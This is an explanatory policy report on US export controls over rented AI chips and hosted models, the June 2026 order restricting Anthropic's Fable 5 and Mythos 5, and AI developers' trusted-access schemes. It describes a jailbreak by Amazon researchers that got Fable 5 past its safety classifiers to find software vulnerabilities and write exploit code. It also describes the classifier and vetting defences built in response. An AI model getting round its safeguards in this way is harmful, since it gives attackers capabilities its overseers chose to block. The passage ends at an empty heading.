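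The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents checked its sites with the Singapore authorities. But Megaspeed's business would generally have been lawful if every chip was in place and Chinese customers were using them remotely from China.

### Early plans to check who rents chips

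In October 2023, two months before they wrote to BIS about rented chips, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published a fuller plan, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking. The government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as technology advanced, so that only customers who might be developing the most capable models faced the checks. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, and they could also suspend customers.

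President Biden's executive order on AI, also from October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. The department published a proposed rule in January 2024. It applied to providers of infrastructure as a service, which rent out computers on which customers run their own programs, and to foreign companies that resold American services. Providers would have had to collect and verify each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and tell the department when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted accounts from particular countries or people.

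Egan and Heim wanted to check only the largest customers, but under the proposed rule a foreign student renting one small server would have gone through the identity check too. Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks rested on an older order from January 2021, which remained in force.

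In May 2025 BIS warned chip exporters that they might need a licence if they knew that a foreign data centre would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This went slightly further than the cloud opinions, which had already restricted knowingly helping certain weapons programmes. The warning didn't affect data centres that didn't know what their customers were training.

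### Remote users of chips sold to China

The United States next addressed remote users in its conditions for selling chips directly to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which was powerful but no longer the company's best.

To qualify for this review, the applicant must list any remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the company receiving the chips must carry out "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent remote use by unauthorised parties, including organisations on the American restricted lists. An independent laboratory in the United States must also examine every shipment before export to confirm that the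 chips have the capabilities stated in the application.

The list of users would work well for a Chinese research institute that shares its machine with two or three others. It works badly for a cloud company, because thousands of customers may open and close accounts after officials have read the application. Officials must then depend on KYC checks carried out by the buyer's own staff, as they did under the safeguard plans. A Chinese cloud company has reason to exclude a small military supplier if serving it could mean losing access to American chips, but it would find it much harder to refuse the Chinese government. The laboratory's test cannot identify who will use a chip, because it measures only what the chip can do.

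### How the November rule works

BIS announced its remote access rule on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The rule is "interim final", which means it applies while the public is still commenting on it. Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment.

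The stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence".)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies a "significant volume of computing power". BIS had used the same approach in the safeguard plans. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access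 to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

The rule covers foreign companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This group is made up of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and North Korea. The citizenship and location of the individual users do not matter. The rule covers the Paris office of a Chinese company, but not a Chinese engineer who works for a French company. Under the safeguard plans, by contrast, nationals of six countries needed American permission as individuals.

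According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule covers advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The EAR normally does not apply to a foreign-made product with only a little American content. This rule has no such exemption, so a covered American chip remains subject to it even if a foreign manufacturer builds the chip into its own server.

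A later change of use also requires a licence. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips to serve Thai banks, loses the banks as customers, and offers the chips to a Chinese AI company. The data centre's owner or operator must then get a licence before providing a significant volume of computing power, even if the centre bought the chips from another data centre and never dealt with the American exporter. This rule would have helped in the 1990s with computers that passed through resellers.

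### How much computing power is significant?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 can carry out about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and about 760 H200s reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

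This threshold is much lower than what a developer needs to train a leading model. If a customer ran 760 H200s for three months at 40% of their peak speed, a normal rate for training, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The same chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting level for large models in Biden's 2023 order. The low threshold brings many medium-sized customers under the rule, but a higher one would have made it easier for a large customer to assemble the computing power it needed from several smaller rentals.

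BIS tried to prevent that by counting "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities that operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between them. This improves on the 1990s, when officials had no way to rate a group of networked computers. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres without anyone needing a licence. It could not easily train one large model across them, because training requires constant communication between chips, but it could run many copies of a finished model or test several smaller ones, since those jobs need little communication between sites.

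Like the old MTOPS limits, the threshold becomes stricter in practice as chips improve. BIS may have to raise it repeatedly or else require licences for ordinary amounts of computing.

### Exemptions and deadlines

The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose the products or posts each user sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can train a recommender system or a language model, and many large internet companies train both. To rely on the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is computing, but it may have only a contract and a plausible explanation to go on. The supercomputer cases show how hard it can be to verify a customer's work when the customer writes the programs.

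A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence if monthly reports are filed. Under this exemption, an American cloud company can receive chips at its data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, but the separate restriction on serving Chinese companies still applies.

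Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than a prohibition, probably because the chips had already arrived and the customers were already using them, so there was no new shipment or change of use to license. The threat is still serious for a business that must keep buying new chips.

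BIS also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats matter because American agents cannot inspect a data centre abroad if the host government refuses.

### What a data centre has to check

Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting chips through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule also covers indirect access to computing power, so a data centre that rents 1,000 H200s to an independent local reseller must find out who the reseller's customers are.

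The licence requirement depends on what the company knows. Awareness of a high probability again counts as knowledge, so ignoring warning signs is risky. A customer may still protect itself with a careful false story, as in the Changsha case.

The table compares these duties with the standard safeguard plan and with the January conditions on chips for China.

| | Standard safeguard plan | Chip licences for China, January 2026 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
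|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Licensed computers in Tier 3 countries | Certain AI chips, such as the H200 | Data centres serving companies from listed countries above 12 million TPP |
| Remote users | BIS must authorise them | Applicant lists those linked to eight places | Data centre establishes who they are and who owns them |
| Purpose | Only activities BIS has approved | Non-military | Recommender systems need no licence; BIS reviews the rest case by case |
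| Who checks the users | Buyer's security staff | Company receiving the chips | Data centre and chip exporter |

The safeguard plan regulated what people ran on the computer, while the new rule mainly regulates who gets computing power and how much. Providers are better at tracking this because they already measure each customer's use for billing. BIS could also use licence conditions under the new rule to require logs or inspections like those in the old plans, though the value of these conditions would again depend on whether anyone read the logs.

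### Does the rule cover hosted models?

A company that rents chips can run any program on them, whereas a customer of a hosted model can only send it requests. BIS's summary of the rule is about computing power supplied to companies and does not mention access to models through an API. The most natural reading is that the rule does not cover ordinary use of a hosted model.

It is less clear whether the rule covers very heavy use of a hosted model. The licence requirement covers direct or indirect access to computing power provided "to or for" a company from a listed country, and BIS wanted to limit running advanced models as well as training them. A popular Chinese app might send a hosted model enough requests to keep 760 H200s busy all day. One could argue that the provider was then supplying that much computing power "for" the app's owner. One could also argue that it was not, because the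 owner never controls the chips and buys only the model's answers. BIS took a similar view of software on an American server in its 2014 cloud opinion.

Even on the broader reading, the rule would do little about dangerous uses of hosted models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network at a median cost of $168 per run. Someone who used a hosted model for a real attack of that size would be far below the threshold, which BIS designed to cover training models and running them at large scale.

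The November 2026 rule also removed the export control category for the weights of the most capable closed models, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally deleted most of it. In June 2026, the government restricted foreigners' use of two Anthropic models through a separate order to the company.

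### Objections from both sides

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their comments. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main subjects. An operator with several sites may have to decide whether to keep its Chinese customers on separate machines so that their use at different sites is not added together. Separating them would make its network less efficient, since providers save money by moving work to whichever site has free capacity.

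Wiley's strongest criticism is that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese remote users. BIS described the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". But Wiley's lawyers, citing the cloud opinions, conclude that export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to Chinese users before November 2026. A company that relied on those opinions has a good argument that it broke no law merely by renting out its chips, though this would not excuse lying to obtain them.

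People who want stricter controls can point to other parts of the text. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so it could in principle approve very large rentals to Chinese companies. The recommender exemption is hard to police. The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. BIS wrote that it covers data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies when someone exports chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. Chips that an American cloud company installs in Virginia go through none of these steps, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent them unless sanctions or the older restrictions on weapons work applied.

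This omission is easier to defend than it looks, because American authorities can search a data centre in Virginia and order its owner to hand over records, but need another government's help to do the same in Malaysia. Those powers achieve little, however, unless someone asks who the customers are. The 2024 proposal to require this never took effect under Biden.

The drafting of the rule also drew criticism. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. BIS must now interpret and enforce a complicated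 rule that other officials drafted, and the Commerce Department, its parent agency, may have been reluctant to act against one of the main companies involved.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give BIS clearer authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the New York Republican Michael Lawler introduced in 2025. The act would extend export controls to remote access. BIS would no longer have to tie its requirements to a shipment or transfer of chips, so it could also regulate foreign customers of data centres in the United States. Lawler told Congress that the existing controls gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions.

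The House passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House has since passed the current version, which was still not law in mid-November 2026. Senators were also considering other proposals, including one to let Congress review licences for chip sales to China and another to have Commerce track chips after export. Lawler's bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

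## The June 2026 order on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Five months before the remote access rule, the Commerce Department claimed a much broader power over remote use. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners everywhere from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence, although ordinary customers never received a copy of either model. The controls, which lasted 18 days, were the first export controls the United States had used against a hosted model.

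Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

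Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking, including many that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company also kept customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

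### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston.

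Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the department telling one company that a specific export needs a licence. Such letters take effect without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could stop foreign access to a product worldwide without asking any of the three other departments that may review an application to export a single computer.

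Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other was a section of the EAR that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

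The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking ability gave some factual basis to the fear that foreign military intelligence would use them. But the firm found no precedent for using that fear to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. A worldwide rule makes it harder for a Chinese intelligence officer to open an account by posing as a Canadian. The officer could still pose as an American, though, and Anthropic had no dependable way to detect that.

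### Why Anthropic shut everyone out

The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic disabled them for all customers that evening. The company explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" and that the order took effect immediately. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. The shutdown took longer. A script that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran against the API lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

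An AI company may know a customer's email address, payment card and internet address. These can help the company estimate where the customer is, but not determine their citizenship. In its records, a German engineer in Chicago would look much like an American colleague in the same office.

Business customers are even harder to sort by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies had built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. Such software sends requests under the company's API key, regardless of which employee or customer prompted them. Anthropic would have had to ask every business to check the nationality of its staff, and many to check their customers as well.

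The order also covered Anthropic's own workforce, the one group whose citizenship the company could easily establish. A nationality rule was workable for employees but potentially harmful. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The supercomputer rules had also restricted people by nationality, but the computer's owner approved named users before giving them passwords. With months to prepare, Anthropic could have collected identity documents in the same way, though it would have had to turn away customers who would not supply them. It could not do so in an evening for a service that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

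This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew its few partner organisations and could have contacted them individually. But these organisations presumably employed foreigners too, so leaving the model running would have been risky. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

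### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made the government's case publicly. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that export controls were therefore a reluctant last resort. Kessler later denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks," he told the House committee, adding that such assessments were the job of the Center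 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that the researchers had essentially asked the model to read some code and repair it, which is routine defensive work. It then tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic named eight models that it tested on the exploit demonstration, and all eight, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it.

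These tests are the most specific evidence either side published, though they come from the company with the most to gain. If the results are accurate, the order took little away from attackers, who could do the same with models that stayed on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter that weekend and asked the government to lift the restrictions.

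The tests do not rule out that a small bypass could be the first step towards what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers had not found one in Fable 5, but the company expected that someone eventually would. It argued that making such bypasses hard to develop, and watching for successful ones, was enough protection. Commerce evidently disagreed, but did not publish how much risk it would accept.

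Anthropic wrote after the dispute that CAISI had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, it is difficult to see how the centre's assessment could have justified an immediate ban.

It is also unclear how long Anthropic had to respond before the letter. Reuters' source said the administration first contacted the company that same Friday, which would have left it hours at most. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick when officials first raised their concerns and whether they gave Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) contains 12 questions, including whether other models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

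Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. None of this establishes why Commerce acted. Two weeks later the government also restrained OpenAI, which is some evidence against a purely personal vendetta, although OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties.

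### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the annex listed more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as also exempting the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls.

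| | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Licence needed for every foreign person | Unchanged | No licence needed |
| Mythos 5 | Licence needed for every foreign person | Listed organisations and their foreign staff exempt | No licence needed |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Exempt for Mythos 5 only | No licence needed |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Commerce was willing to rely on knowing which organisations had it, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone and depended on its classifiers. The exemption also dropped nationality as the test, so foreigners could use Mythos 5 if they worked for an approved organisation. The organisation would be responsible for its staff, much as institutions had been under the safeguard plans.

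Anthropic trained a new classifier to restore access to Fable 5. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. When the classifier blocked a request, users would see a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce, had expected such a settlement and doubted that it would last. "There is never a permanent, foolproof fix," he wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He compared the case with earlier controls on high performance computers and other products, where strict American rules had encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives.

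Spencer Fane's lawyers report that Lutnick's last letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or if "circumstances change". The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

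Anthropic separately promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for joint research. It wrote that, with the controls lifted, it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing partners, both domestic and foreign.

### What is exported when a user sends a prompt?

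Suppose an engineer in Toronto sends her company's code to Fable 5 and receives a paragraph about a flaw in it. Commerce could lawfully have required a licence for this only if something controlled left the United States. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers whether that could have been the model's weights, its output or access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but the engineer never receives them. A control on the weights would apply only to people with direct access to them, such as some of Anthropic's foreign staff.

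The output is a more promising candidate. Rozenshtein suggests that a reply might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop or use equipment or software for cyberattacks. A paragraph about a bug in the engineer's own program probably would not count. To justify blocking every reply, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not tell the two kinds of reply apart. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify any controlled product that the models' answers would help someone make.

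If access itself is an export, the order covered the engineer no matter what she asked. Commerce appears to have assumed that access is an export, which contradicts its own cloud opinions that were still on the BIS website. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, potential access to technology is also not a release under a 2016 BIS rule, because it reveals nothing about the technology.

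Commerce could answer that access to a model lets people copy it through "distillation", in which a developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the programmer's original text.

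That comparison is persuasive for foreigners inside the United States. It is less useful for the engineer in Toronto, because sending object code abroad can still be an ordinary export. But she is not copying the model either. The risk of distillation would justify limits on very heavy users or particular laboratories more readily than a ban on everyone.

Mayer Brown's lawyers take the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS did not already have authority over remote access. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, and it is unclear whether the court ruled on the question.

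### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for government access to new models. According to the research institute IAPS, a developer could ask the government to assess whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The developer could also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and get its help in choosing "trusted partners" for early use. The National Security Agency would run the classified tests that decided which models were covered, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

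Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the 30 days would end when the trusted partners got the model, which might be well before the public did. The period would give officials time to test a model while only its developer has it, when finding a problem would not disrupt any customers. Fable 5, by contrast, was already in public use when Commerce intervened.

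OpenAI was the next company affected. It had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models, but the government asked it to limit the release. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July.

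### Is this a licensing system?

The executive order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Adam Conner nevertheless called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article in Lawfare. He had argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the government now set the standards, influenced who got a model early, and decided when the public could have it. OpenAI had agreed to a request, but only after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

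Conner works for a left-leaning research institute, but the criticism did not come only from the administration's opponents. On the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the arrangement as involuntary preapproval, an outcome its author had predicted when Trump signed the order.

Kessler's testimony supports this reading. Asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The main difference from a real licensing system is that no law requires a developer to get approval before a launch. A company could release a model without asking and challenge any order in court, perhaps successfully. But it might have to withdraw the model until the court ruled, and few companies would want to risk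 that with their most valuable model.

Developers also lack some of the protections of ordinary export licensing, such as published rules and deadlines. Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. Anthropic had also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Both objected to leaving the decision to officials who don't have to explain it. As an example of possible abuse, Conner describes a president who secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party's committee.

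Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the legal group Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for information about the document. Computer makers could at least look up the old MTOPS threshold and calculate whether a product needed a licence. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability. Developers would know whether the government will review a model, but the tests would stay classified.

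In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety testing because AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and under the wording of the 12 June letter its British staff would have needed an American licence to continue.

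## Access rules that AI developers run themselves

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models in June 2026, the company already had its own rules about who could use them. OpenAI and Google have similar rules. The companies' rules apply to their customers all the time, unlike the government's order, which was temporary.

### Barred countries and owners

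Anthropic does not sell access to its models in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, among other places, RTÉ reported in September 2025. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Some companies from the barred countries had been getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries, wherever it operates. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so even a well-meaning subsidiary might have to comply.

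An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Giving up that much revenue voluntarily is some evidence that the company was serious about the rule. BIS also made ownership the test in its November 2026 rule on rented chips, but a developer can apply such a test only if it knows who its customers are.

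### Checking identities

Anthropic asks only some users to prove their identity. The request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check, according to *Identity verification on Claude*. The user photographs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

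Anthropic accepts passports, national identity cards and driving licences from most countries. A driving licence often does not prove citizenship, so these checks would not have satisfied the June order even if every customer had passed one. The checks make it harder to open many accounts under false names, but they do not show what a person intends to do.

### Who gets the cybersecurity models

Public models refuse some legitimate security work because a request to test a break-in can look the same from a bank's own staff as from a thief. Under trusted access schemes, models refuse fewer of these requests from vetted users.

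Anthropic's scheme has grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), only a small group of organisations had its strongest model in April. By November, individuals with an ordinary paid subscription could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, and the company aimed to answer them within two days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access covers building attacks and authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the US government takes part in reviewing every applicant.

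OpenAI has two access tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that Google's scheme, Fairwind, started in September 2026 with more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the scheme's conditions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
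| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only | Not admitted |
| Organisations | All three tiers | Blue and Red, with separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model | Governments, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms first |
| Evidence | Identity or business check; for attack work, accreditations, published research or past test reports | Identity check for individuals; details of the organisation, its security skills and planned work | Background check on security history and ethical record |
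| Who may use it | Up to 75 people for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access | Staff and projects that an administrator has enabled | Internal security teams |
| Extra monitoring | Anthropic keeps logs, with exceptions | GPT-6 Cyber works only from approved internet addresses | The organisation must track its employees' use |

Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Such evidence is a good way to establish that a security firm exists and is competent, but it is less useful against a hostile government, whose hackers may also have real skills and a registered company.

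For Red Team Access, Anthropic also requires organisation-controlled devices and background checks on staff, but it accepts the applicant's own statement that these are in place. It enforces some other rules through software. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's API console exceeds its limit of approved people, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

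OpenAI is stricter with individuals than Anthropic is. Only organisations approved for Daybreak Red can get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. Daybreak Blue does not offer them. According to OpenAI, individual members of Blue had until 1 October 2026 to meet stricter sign-in rules. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must also pass government ID and know-your-customer checks.

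Under any vetting scheme, a thief with an approved user's password gets that user's access. The sign-in rules address this weakness. Anthropic likewise makes Defense Access members replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys.

OpenAI and Google forbid members to resell their access. Anthropic lets approved firms use the models on work for clients, but the clients may not send prompts or see the models' raw output. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

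### Who gets the biology models

For biology, OpenAI mainly vets institutions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an applicant to prove its identity, have a research purpose that fits its mission, and name someone to oversee the access and watch for insider threats. The applicant must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access.

OpenAI offers its more specialised biology models, called GPT-Rosalind, in two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Research tier for frontier work and a Discovery tier for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly, even though it is less powerful. This may be because OpenAI has vetted Research users more thoroughly and uses monitoring to make up for lighter checks on Discovery users.

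Anthropic sends life-science research questions from its public Fable model to its less capable Opus models. Vetted scientists can use Mythos through a programme that Anthropic runs with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported that the first participants had enrolled and that the company planned to admit more.

### Who keeps the logs

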